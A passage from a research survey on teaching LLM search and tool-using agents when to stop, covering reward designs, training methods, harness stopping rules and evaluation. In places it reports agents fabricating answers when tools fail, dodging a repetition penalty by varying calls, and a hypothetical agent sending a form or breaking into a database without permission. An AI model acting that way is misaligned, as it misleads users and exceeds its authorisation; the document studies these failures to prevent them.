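This score gives 0 for a wrong answer, an abstention or an exhausted budget, and it doesn't penalize calls. An agent that is 60% sure of its answer scores 0.6 on average if it answers now. If it makes another call first, it can still give the same answer or a better one, so its expected score can't fall as long as it saves one action for answering. The agent also never gains by abstaining, because even a wild guess is sometimes right.

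This means extra calls neither lower nor raise the score by themselves. They become more common because reinforcement strengthens everything the agent did in a successful run. If searching helps the agent find an answer and it then makes two redundant searches, training makes all of those searches more likely.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way. The models earned a reward only when their answer exactly matched the reference, and the prompt included the sentence "You can search as many times as you want." Averaged over seven sets of questions, a trained model with 7 billion parameters got 43.1% right, compared with 30.4% for a model that received search results once before answering. The trained model also searched more and more as training went on. As described earlier, Search-R1 didn't become more likely to stop after a longer run of failed searches.

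*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured redundant searching in a model trained on outcomes alone. Runs without any search had almost disappeared by step 50, and the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about 50%.

However, outcome-only training doesn't always increase the number of searches. In *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 1.14 to 2.01 searches on a set of single-fact questions, but lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's average from 1.71 to 1.02. The measured rate of over-searching rose for both. Part of that rise may come from the measure, which counts a search as unnecessary only if the agent could already have answered correctly, so a model that rarely answers correctly will rarely be counted as over-searching.

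### Pricing errors and calls

A better reward gives the agent +1 for a right answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts c for each call. If the agent is right with probability p, answering now earns

p − w(1 − p)

on average. This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, when

p > w/(1 + w)

The agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure when w = 1, more than 75% sure when w = 3, and more than 90% sure when w = 9. When w = 0, it should always answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common scheme of +1, −1 and 0 fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are.

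The agent also needs to know when to stop searching. Stopping is worth V(p), which is p − w(1 − p) or 0, whichever is larger. If another call would change the agent's confidence from p to p′, it should make the call when

E[V(p′)] − V(p) > c

The simplest case is a search that shows whether the agent's answer is right but offers no alternative. If the agent is below the bar, the search turns an abstention into a right answer with probability p, so it is worth p. If the agent is above the bar, the search prevents a wrong answer with probability 1 − p, so it is worth w(1 − p). The search is worth most when the agent is exactly at the bar, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

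Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its answer and each call carries a penalty of 0.05. As in the earlier example of a faulty tool, the search tool works with probability 0.7 and, if it works, gives a useful result half the time. A useful result settles the question, while a useless one leaves the agent's confidence unchanged.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (w) | Confidence needed to answer | Useless results before stopping | What the agent then does |
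| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | Answers |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | Answers |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | Answers |
| 9 | 90% | 5 | Abstains |

With w = 3, for example, settling the question is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. After three useless results, the next call has an 11% chance of settling it, so its expected value is 0.068, which is more than the penalty for making it. After four, the value falls to 0.038. A larger penalty for errors makes the agent search longer, because catching a mistake is then worth more.

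### When charges and credits backfire

A penalty for each tool call can stop an agent from learning to search. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0, and each search subtracts 0.05. On a hard question that requires four searches, a half-trained agent finds the answer only 15% of the time and otherwise abstains. Its average reward for searching is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so it does better by giving up at once. But if it gives up, it misses the practice that might have raised its success rate to 60% and its average reward to 0.40.

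This may be what happened when Tang, Yang and their coauthors applied a flat penalty for search calls. The model searched much less and became less accurate than one trained on outcomes alone, and its training collapsed around step 250. The right amount of searching also changed as the model learned. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

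Their own method, SAAS, therefore trains only for accuracy until performance on practice questions stops improving. It then has the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If enough attempts without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes searches beyond the smallest number used in any successful attempt. It applies no penalty when the evidence is unclear.

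With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS averaged 48.7% accuracy and 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1 got 42.9% with 1.25 searches, and another method, HiPRAG, got 49.8% with 2.19. On one set of questions, however, SAAS was 8.2 percentage points less accurate than HiPRAG.

The smallest number of searches in any successful attempt is also a questionable standard. If one attempt in sixteen guesses correctly after a single search, the method penalizes the other correct attempts for checking. And because it penalizes only correct answers, an agent that can't find the answer scores the same whether it gives up after one search or thirty. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) also reduces the reward for a correct answer if the model searched at all, but applies no search penalty to a wrong one. These designs can reduce redundant searching on solvable questions, but they give no direct incentive to leave an unproductive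 source.

Rewarding abstention can stall training because it raises the confidence an agent needs before it should answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −w, and abstaining earns a instead of 0, the agent should answer only if its chance of being right is above (a + w)/(1 + w). With w = 1 and a = 0.5, that threshold is 75%, which may exclude most questions early in training. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every attempt abstains, the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing from that question.

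*TIAR* bases the reward for abstaining on a question's difficulty, from +1 when every attempted answer is wrong to −1 when every one is right. This discourages abstention on easy questions. But on a question the model always gets wrong, abstaining gets the same reward as a correct answer, even if a better search would have found the answer.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Another approach is to show a model examples of when to stop, but the model may learn an irrelevant cue, such as the length of the conversation. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with pairs of nearly identical histories, only one of which contains enough information. In the supplier case, both histories might contain the same four searches, but the last result would be the current price list in one, where the agent should stop, and an old list in the other, where it should keep searching.

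The researchers built such pairs from simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, covering 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each question and answer, a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, tried to diagnose the patient several times. When an exchange raised the model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the researchers labeled the conversation through that exchange "terminate". They then replaced the last exchange with another that left the success rate below 30%, and labeled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the results.

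On 100 new problems, the trained model chose better stopping points than both the original model and a version trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It also did better than asking a fixed number of questions equal to its own average. On 200 problems in dermatology, a field outside its training, its advantage over a fixed number was smaller, and the other two models did worse than a fixed number.

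After training on ordinary examples, the model became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had revealed. After training on pairs, its chance of stopping jumped when the decisive fact appeared. The published curves cover only three conversations, but they suggest that training on pairs can get a model to stop based on evidence, which most agents did not do when their search tools failed.

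The explanations are less clearly useful. They improved the overall stopping results, but when models classified 102 histories as sufficient or insufficient, the one trained without explanations was right 84.9% of the time and the one trained with them 66.3%. The researchers argue that the explanations made the model's internal representations more general. However, they tested this on only about 30 histories, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

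The labels also reflect what was enough for Llama-3.1-8B. A better diagnostician might need fewer facts, and a more cautious one might want to rule out a second disease. The selection favors cases in which one fact is decisive over those in which evidence accumulates gradually. Finally, a better question was available in every "continue" example, so the training data include no history in which the model lacks the answer and should stop anyway, as an agent with a broken tool should.

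### Replaying the decision to search

Zhang, Dong and their coauthors find stopping errors in an agent's own runs. They return to each point where the agent searched and make it answer from the information it already had instead. If that answer is right, they record an over-search and teach the agent to prefer answering there. If the agent's final answer was wrong, they record an under-search, make the agent search again, and teach it to prefer the improved run. They train two Search-R1 agents on 20,000 such preferences.

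The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent on three sets of questions, from the simplest to those that required the most searches.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Searches before | Searches after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 38.1% | 39.4% | 2.01 | 1.90 |
| HotpotQA | 40.7% | 41.4% | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.7% | 47.8% | 3.20 | 3.11 |

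The improvements were small, although the researchers call them substantial. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points and the number of searches fell by 3% to 6%. The 14-billion-parameter agent improved by similar amounts. The main achievement was improving accuracy and efficiency together.

Training on only one kind of error shifted the agent too far in the other direction. On Natural Questions, training only on preferences from over-searches reduced the average number of searches to 1.76 but raised the under-search rate from 52.1% to 53.6%. Training only on preferences from under-searches raised the average to 2.22 and lowered the under-search rate to 44.1%, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

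A single forced answer is a poor test of whether the agent knew enough, because it may be a lucky guess, especially when a question has few possible answers. On HotpotQA, the measured over-search rate was 73.8% for questions that compare two things and 31.9% for questions that require a chain of facts. Lucky guesses may explain some of this gap, which the researchers attribute to inefficient searching. Many comparison questions ask which of two people is older or which of two magazines appeared first, so a guess is right half the time. Training on these labels could teach an agent to answer when it is only 50% confident. Forcing several answers and requiring most of them to be right would be a safer test.

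The opposite label is just as crude, because the method treats any wrong final answer as a sign that the agent needed more information, even if the agent had the right page and misread it.

### Giving the agent the probabilities

An agent can't compare the value of a tool call with its cost if it doesn't know either. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the agent's prompt.

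The first experiment used a version of Pandora's problem in which one of three boxes contained a prize. The agent could open a box to check it, which multiplied its eventual reward by a known factor γ, or choose a box and end the game. With only two boxes, checking one always reveals where the prize is, so the agent should check if its best guess has a probability below γ and choose immediately if the probability is above γ.

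With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference policy in 23% of 100 three-box games when the prompt left out the probabilities and 94% when it included them. With reasoning off, including the probabilities raised the rate only from 11% to 20%. The small models in the experiments with broken search tools did not use a running count of useless results in a similar way. The box game suggests that a small model can make this kind of decision if it is given explicit probabilities and allowed to reason, though the game is much simpler than a real search.

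On factual questions, the researchers asked the model how confident it was and adjusted that confidence using its record on other questions. This cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.03. Each search multiplied the reward by γ, which varied between questions. If searching leads to a right answer 58% of the time and γ is 0.4, the expected reward from searching is about 0.23, so the model should answer from memory if it is more than 23% sure.

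| Method | Share of questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without probabilities | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Decides with probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The gain over the model's unaided decisions was small. A third task tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the same skill. The agent had to write code to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run the code and see whether it worked, and the relative penalties for the two varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, however large the penalty for testing. When the prompt also included the probability of each format, which a tiny model predicted from the file's name, the trained agent adapted to the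 penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without the probabilities.

Training on a range of costs was therefore not enough to make the agent respond to cost. But the method needs a reliable source of probabilities. In this task, file names helped predict formats, and the developers had many similar files to learn from. An agent using a new website has no comparable record of how often its searches succeed.

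### Training with broken tools

Agents trained only with working tools never have to learn when to stop using a broken one. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds failures to existing customer-service tasks and controls what the agent must do about them. In some runs, the original tool fails now and then, and retrying can work. In others, it is blocked throughout, but another tool can do the same job. In the rest, every useful route is blocked, and the agent should hand the task to a person.

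The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks. They started with runs in which retrying could work and gradually added runs in which it could not, until 25% of runs were impossible. A success earned 1 point, minus 0.02 for each turn beyond the twelfth, so a success that took 22 turns earned 0.8. An unfinished task earned up to 0.3 points for completing some of the required actions. Making the same call three times halved the reward, and making it a fourth time reduced the reward to zero.

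During training, the prompt included a note listing alternative tools, rules for retrying and handing off, and estimates of how often the agent recovered from each kind of error. The table shows success on 402 new tasks, run with failures and the standard set of tools. Without failures, the original model completed 64.3% of the same tasks.

| Model | Without the note | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
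| Original | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Trained | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The note helped more than the training did. However, its estimates were updated during testing with the outcomes of earlier tasks, which a deployed agent might not get.

These results cover only tasks the agent could complete. Chen, Nguyen and their coauthors gave no reward for correctly handing off an impossible task, because they worried this would teach the agent to stop too soon. The share of runs with a handoff rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, but nobody checked whether those handoffs were right. The experiment therefore supports training agents to retry and switch tools, but it does not show whether error injection can teach them to give up at the right time.

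An agent can also get around the penalty for repetition by varying its calls, as Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did with the unresponsive machine in ImpasseBench.

The kinds of fault used in training also matter. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents with nine kinds of tool fault and found that 6–26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended with a false answer stated as fact. Faults that returned partial data led to the most fabrication, up to 38%, whereas agents usually reported the failure honestly when a tool refused outright. An agent trained only on clear error messages would get little practice with partial data, the more dangerous kind of fault.

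Training can also teach agents to retry unsafely. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns an error message never takes effect, so repeating it is always harmless. On real systems, a request may go through even if its confirmation is lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents that simply retried after such failures often repeated actions that had already succeeded. If the supplier's quote form times out, the agent should check whether the request arrived before sending another.

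### Teaching agents to explore more

Reinforcement learning can also correct the opposite error, settling too early. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a "bandit" task in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, which is like a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The agent divides 50 turns between trying new machines and playing the best one it has found. With ten machines, Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of them, and the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40%.

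The largest model often failed to act on its own calculations. When the researchers asked it to work through a standard algorithm for this problem, its calculations identified the right machine 87% of the time. In those cases, it still played the best machine it had already tried 58% of the time and the right one only 21%. This resembles the behavior of agents that judge a source useless and query it again, except that these models explored too little.

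Training the 2-billion-parameter model on the payouts increased the share of machines it tried by 12%. Adding a bonus of 1 point for each untried machine raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training also made the model less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history, though this tendency remained strong after many repetitions.

Rewarding an agent for trying new actions is reasonable when every action is harmless. But when a supplier agent has exhausted its ordinary sources, the actions it hasn't tried include sending the quote form and breaking into the distributor's database. The reward would encourage these calls, which a careful agent should avoid.

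### A proposed training recipe

The recipe below is a proposal that combines parts of these methods. Nobody has tested the combination.

Developers would first train the agent for accuracy alone, so that it learns to search before it learns to use fewer searches. They would then show it matched histories like those in *CaRT*, with a third label, "hand back", for histories in which no permitted call is likely to help. To decide whether a history contains enough information, they would make the agent answer from that history several times instead of once.

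The next stage would be reinforcement learning on tasks with planted faults. Some faults would clear after a few calls and others would be permanent, but the two would look the same at first. Some would return plausible but incomplete data, and some would report an error after the action had gone through. For each permanent fault, the developers would specify in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, as in ImpasseBench.

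The reward would be +1 for a right answer and −w for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each tool call and a penalty for side effects. A handoff would earn credit only if the task was truly blocked, the agent had gathered enough evidence, and its report was accurate. Any other handoff would earn 0. Both w and the call penalty would vary between tasks, and the prompt would state them along with any available estimates of the tools' reliability.

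The table applies this reward to the supplier case with w = 3. Each call subtracts 0.01, a justified handoff adds 0.5, and contacting an outsider without permission subtracts 1. Five useless results in a row count as sufficient evidence. In the last column, the search tool recovers after three bad results and the fourth search finds the price.

| What the agent does | Tool never recovers | Tool recovers |
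| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands back after one useless result | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hands back after five | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Searches until its budget of 30 runs out | −0.30 | 0.96 |
| Invents a price after five | −3.05 | 0.96 |
| Sends the quote form after five and gets the price | −0.06 | 0.96 |

If every tool recovered, the last four policies would score the same, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the honest handoff. If no tool recovered and every handoff earned credit, handing back at the first useless result would score highest. The scoring favors the second policy because only some tools recover and only some handoffs earn credit.

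If the side-effect penalty is too small, the agent can earn more by acting without permission than by handing off. At 0.27, the harm assumed for the form in an earlier example, sending the form without permission would earn 0.67, more than the handoff. Like the impact penalties above, the side-effect penalty should apply when the agent acts, but not to ordinary lookups. The harness should still block forbidden calls, such as a break-in.

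The recipe still depends on the trainer's judgment. An agent could learn to make exactly five failed searches and then hand the task back, even when a real tool usually recovers after six. Varying the evidence required from one fault to another would reduce the reward for such a fixed habit, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough for each fault.

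## Stopping rules that run outside the model

Many developers can't retrain the model behind their agent, because another company owns it. But they can change the harness, the code that handles every tool call. It can end the search, reject the model's attempt to finish, or add a reminder to a tool result.

The simplest rule is a step limit, which requires no knowledge of the task and works well as a backstop. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that stops when it judges its evidence sufficient, or after 20 rounds at the latest. On each of four benchmarks, the limit ended at most 4.7% of searches. When it did, the agent returned the evidence it had gathered so far instead of just an error.

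Other rules depend on what happens during the search. They may track how useful recent results are, how well the evidence supports the answer, the price of further tool calls, or signs that the search has stalled.

### The value of recent results

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) gives each search a utility, which is the average of its novelty and its effectiveness, both between 0 and 1. Novelty is low when the new passages resemble earlier ones. Effectiveness measures how much the new passages raise the average log-probability the model assigns to each token of the correct answer. It is 0 for a rise of 0.3 or less, 1 for a rise of 3 or more, and increases linearly in between.

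The search should stop after step l if the best of the last m utilities is below a threshold δ:

max(U(l − m + 1), …, U(l)) < δ

By default, m is 2 and δ is 0.2. A second rule guards against stopping too soon. If the agent tries to answer when its last two utilities were both at least 0.3 and its answer score is still −2 or lower, it must search once more. At a score of −2, the model gives each token of the correct answer a probability of about 14%.

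Here is an invented run in which the answer score starts at −5.

| Search | Novelty | Answer score | Effectiveness | Utility | Best of last two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | −3.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2.51 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −2.31 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −2.31 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the agent tries to answer after the second search, the second rule makes it search again, because both utilities are high enough and the score is still below −2. The third search adds little, but one weak result isn't enough to stop. After the fourth, the higher of the last two utilities is 0.15, so the search ends.

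Xiong and colleagues apply these rules only during training. A controller adds messages such as "Stop searching" to the model's practice runs, and the researchers phase the messages out. Training takes 29% longer, but the trained model searches without the controller and needs no extra calls.

The method reduced both kinds of error. Compared with a version trained without the controller, a 3-billion-parameter model searched less on single-fact questions (1.6 searches instead of 2.0) and more on questions that required several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8). Its average accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1. The model still reached 38.0% without the two rules, so better stopping accounted for only part of this gain. Much of the rest came from showing the model short summaries first and letting it choose which to expand.

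On live tasks, a harness has no correct answer to check against, so these rules would need a substitute for the answer score. The researchers tried one that measures how far new evidence shifts the model's beliefs and reduces its uncertainty. Models trained with it averaged 37.3%, but nobody has tested it as a live stopping rule.

This rule could also fail in the supplier case. A search with a novelty of 0.4 has a utility of at least 0.2 even if its results are useless. If the broken search tool keeps returning pages on new topics, such as pumps and then irrigation, the search may never meet the condition for stopping. Multiplying novelty by effectiveness would fix this, but models trained that way were slightly less accurate (38.9%).

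The stopping rule in *HepUKE* (2026), which describes an agent for particle-physics research, has a similar gap. The rule combines the predicted value of another round with the number of searches so far and other signals, but it never stops the agent after a round in which every search comes back empty. An agent searching a source that returns nothing would need a separate limit.

### Support for the answer

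*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) starts from a list of the facts a question requires, such as the price and the discount in the earlier valve example. After each search, a small model called the verifier compares the new sentences with each required fact and labels them a match, a partial match or no match. The harness stops the search when every fact has a match.

The researchers tested the rule on three sets of questions with two small agents that made opposite errors. The 3-billion-parameter agent used its entire search budget on 78–88% of questions. When a small model wrote the list of required facts, the rule reduced searches by 17%, 18% and 2% on the three sets, and statistical tests ruled out an accuracy loss of two points or more. With lists taken from the benchmarks' own annotations, which a real agent wouldn't have, the reductions were 37%, 45% and 20%.

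The 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it did so while some facts still had no match. When the researchers made it continue in those cases, its overall accuracy rose by 2.8 to 7.1 points with model-written lists.

*HALT* checks whether the evidence is there, but not whether the agent uses it correctly. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a method called Evidence-Carrying Termination that also checks the answer. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the claims the answer must contain, what each must cover and which calculations are allowed. During the run, the harness records every tool result in a ledger. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links each claim to entries in the ledger.

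Suppose the manager asks how much the company spent on valves in 2025. In its certificate, the agent would cite the invoices and name the calculation, a sum. A program then checks that the cited invoices are in the ledger, that the lookups succeeded, that the invoices are for valves bought in 2025, and that they add up to the stated total. If any check fails, the agent receives the reasons and has to continue.

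Liu first tested this on fixed snapshots of runs, combining 36 tasks with eight planted faults, such as a missing claim or a result about the wrong entity. The agent should have continued in all 288 combinations. Evidence-Carrying Termination never allowed it to finish, while an existing completion checker allowed it to finish 252 times and a language model that read the whole record allowed it 56 times. Evidence-Carrying Termination also accepted all 36 faultless runs, while the language model rejected 18 of them.

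The comparison with the existing checker makes the method look better than it is. The checker was a weak baseline because it allowed 252 unsafe completions, the same number as a rule that accepted the agent's claim to be finished. Liu also acknowledges that the planted faults closely matched what the certificate checks for.

A second test used live runs. In 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, no agent finished prematurely under Evidence-Carrying Termination, compared with 40 under the existing checker, which now also had a chance to recover from getting stuck. Refusing every completion would also have prevented premature finishes, so it matters that the agents still finished their work. Across all 132 runs, including those that started with complete evidence, they gave supported answers in 97, compared with 92 under the checker.

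### The price of more tools

The cost-aware policy from Feng and colleagues, described earlier, chooses how many tools an agent receives. It scores 1 if the agent gets every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each tool provided. In their main test on retail tasks, the penalty was 0.12 per tool when it was the same for all tools. For a task that requires four tools, the score is 0.52 if the policy stops at those four, 0.16 if it provides all seven, and −0.36 if it stops at three.

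Stopping one tool short is therefore much worse than adding three unnecessary ones. In live runs, agents succeeded on 67% of tasks when they had exactly the required tools, but on 24% when the researchers removed one.

To train the stopping policy, a developer needs the cost of each tool and a record of which tools past tasks required. The policy is a small statistical model that adds no calls. Because it decides before any tool runs, it can't respond to a source that fails during the task.

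### Signs of a stalled search

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg et al., 2026) describes a harness that looks for signs that a long search has stopped making progress. After each query, the harness calculates what share of the documents is new, how many of the question's criteria the evidence satisfies, how much the query differs from the last one, and whether it is still on topic. A language model uses these figures to choose whether to let the agent continue, redirect it with a critique and a new query, or make it answer.

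On a benchmark of hard research questions, this reduced the number of searches by an average of 14 and raised accuracy by about three percentage points across seven agents. The effect varied between agents, as these four examples show.

| Agent | Searches without → with controller | Accuracy without → with controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9% → 47.9% |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8% → 51.3% |
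| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5% → 29.7% |
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7% → 12.0% |

AgentCPM-Report tended to stop too soon, and the controller made it search more. It then found 30.5% of the relevant documents instead of 18.6%, though its accuracy barely changed.

Some of the improvement may have come from using a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the controller and wrote the new queries, while several of the agents used smaller models. But two agents that already ran on Sonnet 4.5 also gained about 3.5 points, so the stronger model can't explain all of the improvement.

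Among the questions where the controller stopped the agent, the agent found fewer relevant documents than it had without the controller in 18% of cases and more in 35%.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, a monitor for coding agents. ToolPulse sends a reminder when an agent makes the same call three times in a row, repeats a cycle of actions three times, or gets the same error twice without changing anything in between. It also sends one when the agent's recent behavior is very similar over several steps. The agent still decides what to do next.

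Many of the alarms were false. The researchers had a language model review the alarms about similar behavior, and it judged only 1,134 of 1,841 valid. Alarms about repeated errors were more reliable, with 110 of 154 valid, and agents made a real change of approach after 100 of those. Short reminders worked better overall than detailed advice. However, reminders about identical calls had little lasting effect. Agents stopped repeating themselves for good after only 20 of 164 such alarms.

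ToolPulse changed the agents' behavior but had little effect on how many bugs they fixed. The agents repaired 101 of 270 bugs without it and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the type of reminder. The monitor in ImpasseBench had a larger effect on completed repairs, but there a request for help triggered a script that removed the obstacle, which a reminder alone can't do.

### Comparison with a step limit

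The table compares what each method requires and which errors it can prevent.

| Method | What it must know | Extra work | Errors it can prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step limit | Nothing about the task | None | Late stops |
| Xiong and colleagues | The correct answer, or a substitute | Longer training | Both |
| Roh and Han | The facts a question requires | About 5,000–8,500 tokens per question | Both |
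| Liu | The required claims and permitted calculations | 0.9 turns, 4,653 tokens and 0.045 tool calls per run | Early stops |
| Feng and colleagues | Tool costs and the tools past tasks required | A ranking of the tools | Both, but only when choosing tools |
| Soudani and colleagues | Which documents are new and, ideally, which criteria they satisfy | About 10% of the agent's running time | Both |
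| Yang and colleagues | Recent calls, errors and file changes | A reminder, sometimes written by a second model | Late stops, if the agent responds |

A stopping rule can use more tokens and still make an agent faster. *HALT*'s verifier reads a lot of text, but it reads quickly and avoids searches, which are slower. In a timed test with model-written lists of facts, the rule cut the average time per question from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 seconds.

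The extra information doesn't always improve accuracy much. On one set of questions, Roh and Han looked at the cases where the 7-billion-parameter agent had stopped too soon, where its accuracy was 16.2%. Continuing until every fact had a match raised accuracy to 32.3%, but always continuing to the limit of eight searches raised it almost as much, to 31.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from searching longer, and the rule's main advantage was using fewer searches.

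Feng and colleagues found a clearer benefit from choosing the number of tools separately for each task. On retail tasks, their policy achieved an average payoff of 0.400, compared with 0.300 for the best fixed number. A policy that knew exactly which tools each task required would have achieved 0.513.

For long research tasks, whether a step limit works as well as the controller depends on the agent. Four of the seven agents that Soudani and colleagues tested were close to their final accuracy after several searches, so a well-chosen limit would probably have saved much of the effort that the controller saved. Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving throughout its long runs, so a limit would have made it miss some correct answers. The controller cut Tongyi DeepResearch's searches by more than half and still made it more accurate, because the controller could redirect the agent as well as stop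 it.

A step limit is no substitute for Liu's certificate, because it does nothing to stop an agent from finishing too soon.

### Where the rules break down

A threshold that works for one source may fail for another. Roh and Han tried six thresholds for two rival rules that used trained classifiers, and none saved many searches on all three question sets without losing accuracy. One threshold worked well on one set but lowered accuracy by more than two points on another. Xiong and colleagues found that moderate changes to their thresholds made little difference, but all their main tests used the same copy of Wikipedia. The enforced rule of stopping after five useless results had a similar weakness, because it did harm when a source recovered just after the fifth.

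*HALT*'s rule was much less useful when the agent searched all of Wikipedia. In the main tests, the agent searched a small set of paragraphs that was certain to contain the evidence, and the rule ended the search on 67.6% of one set of questions. With Wikipedia, this fell to 6.4% because the agent often failed to find the evidence. The rule correctly did not treat those searches as complete, but it had no way to end them, so it reduced searching by only 4%.

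A verifier may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the 3-billion-parameter *HALT* experiments, the same base model ran the agent, wrote the list of required facts and, after extra training, checked the evidence. If it misinterprets a question, it may list the wrong facts, search for them and confirm that it has found them. The model-written lists matched the benchmark's annotations only moderately well, scoring 0.70 and 0.46 out of 1 on two of the question sets. Soudani and colleagues found that their controller worked better without the criteria signal when a language model had to write the criteria.

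Using a different model as the verifier should help, but two models can misread a question in the same way. Liu's program avoids this problem in its checks by comparing records and redoing calculations without a language model. The remaining risk is that the contract may leave out something important.

Even a complete certificate shows only that the answer matches the record. The supplier's old price list does give a price of €42, so the certificate will pass if the contract requires only a price from the supplier's own website, even though that price is fourteen months old. The certificate will fail if the contract also requires a list from the current month. But no contract can guarantee that the supplier keeps its website up to date, and Liu points out that the software that records tool results could be faulty or dishonest.

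Rules against early stopping can also encourage an agent to persist too long. If the current price isn't available anywhere, the supplier agent can't produce a valid certificate, and the harness will keep instructing it to continue. The agent may then turn to the quote form. Soudani and colleagues' controller carries a similar risk because its redirections prompt the agent for a "substantially different and potentially creative search query". This is harmless when the agent can only search a fixed collection of documents, but an agent with a browser might try actions other than searching.

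A completion check should therefore apply only when the agent presents an answer as finished, and the agent should always be free to hand the task back. For the supplier agent, the harness could require a dated price list before it accepts a current price, end the search after several useless results in a row, and keep a step limit in case both rules fail. If either limit ends the search, the harness should ask the agent for a handoff report. It should also block the quote form until the manager approves it, since none of these stopping rules checks whether the next call is allowed.

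## Testing whether stopping is calibrated

A developer who has trained an agent to stop well, or added stopping rules to its harness, still has to test whether this worked. A good test must show that the agent decides when to stop based on the evidence, adjusts its effort to the stakes and the price of a call, rarely stops too early or too late, and rarely causes side effects.

A success score doesn't show whether an agent's stopping is calibrated. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. In 80 of them, the search tool works and finds the answer within five calls, averaging three. In the other 20, the tool is broken. One agent answers as soon as it has what it needs and gives up after five useless results. Another always makes ten calls and then answers, regardless of what it finds. Both succeed on 80% of tasks, but the first makes 340 calls and the second makes 1,000. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale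 and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the wider problem compliance bias and argues that benchmark scores reward agents for going ahead even when they lack the information or authority to do so safely.

Counting only late stops can also mislead. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) tests a rule that ends a research system's work when its beliefs hardly change from one round to the next. In 40 runs, neither this rule nor a fixed limit of one round ever continued too long, whereas a fixed limit of three rounds used 62.5% of its effort on beliefs that had already settled. The rule left too many claims unresolved in 77.5% of runs and the one-round limit in 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated replies to the system's questions contained nothing new in 36 of the 40 runs, so there was almost never a reason to continue. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a rule that responds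 to evidence from one that always stops after the first round.

### Loss against the best stopping point

A more informative measure compares the agent's stopping point with the best one in hindsight. If U(k) is the value of the result after k calls minus the cost of those calls, and the agent stops after τ calls, its hindsight loss is

loss = max U(k) − U(τ)

where the maximum covers every point at which the agent could have stopped.

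Suppose an agent's answer has a 30% chance of being right at the start, 60% after two calls and 90% after four, with no improvement after that. A right answer scores 1 and each call deducts 0.05. Stopping after four calls gives the highest expected score, 0.70, compared with 0.50 after two calls and 0.60 after six. If each call deducts 0.20 instead, the agent should answer immediately. An agent that makes four calls in both cases isn't responding to the size of the deduction.

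Feng and colleagues proved that this loss equals the sum of what the agent gives up at each wrong decision, so a tester can split the total into losses from stopping early and losses from stopping late. In the run of six calls, the agent wrongly continued twice, losing 0.05 each time.

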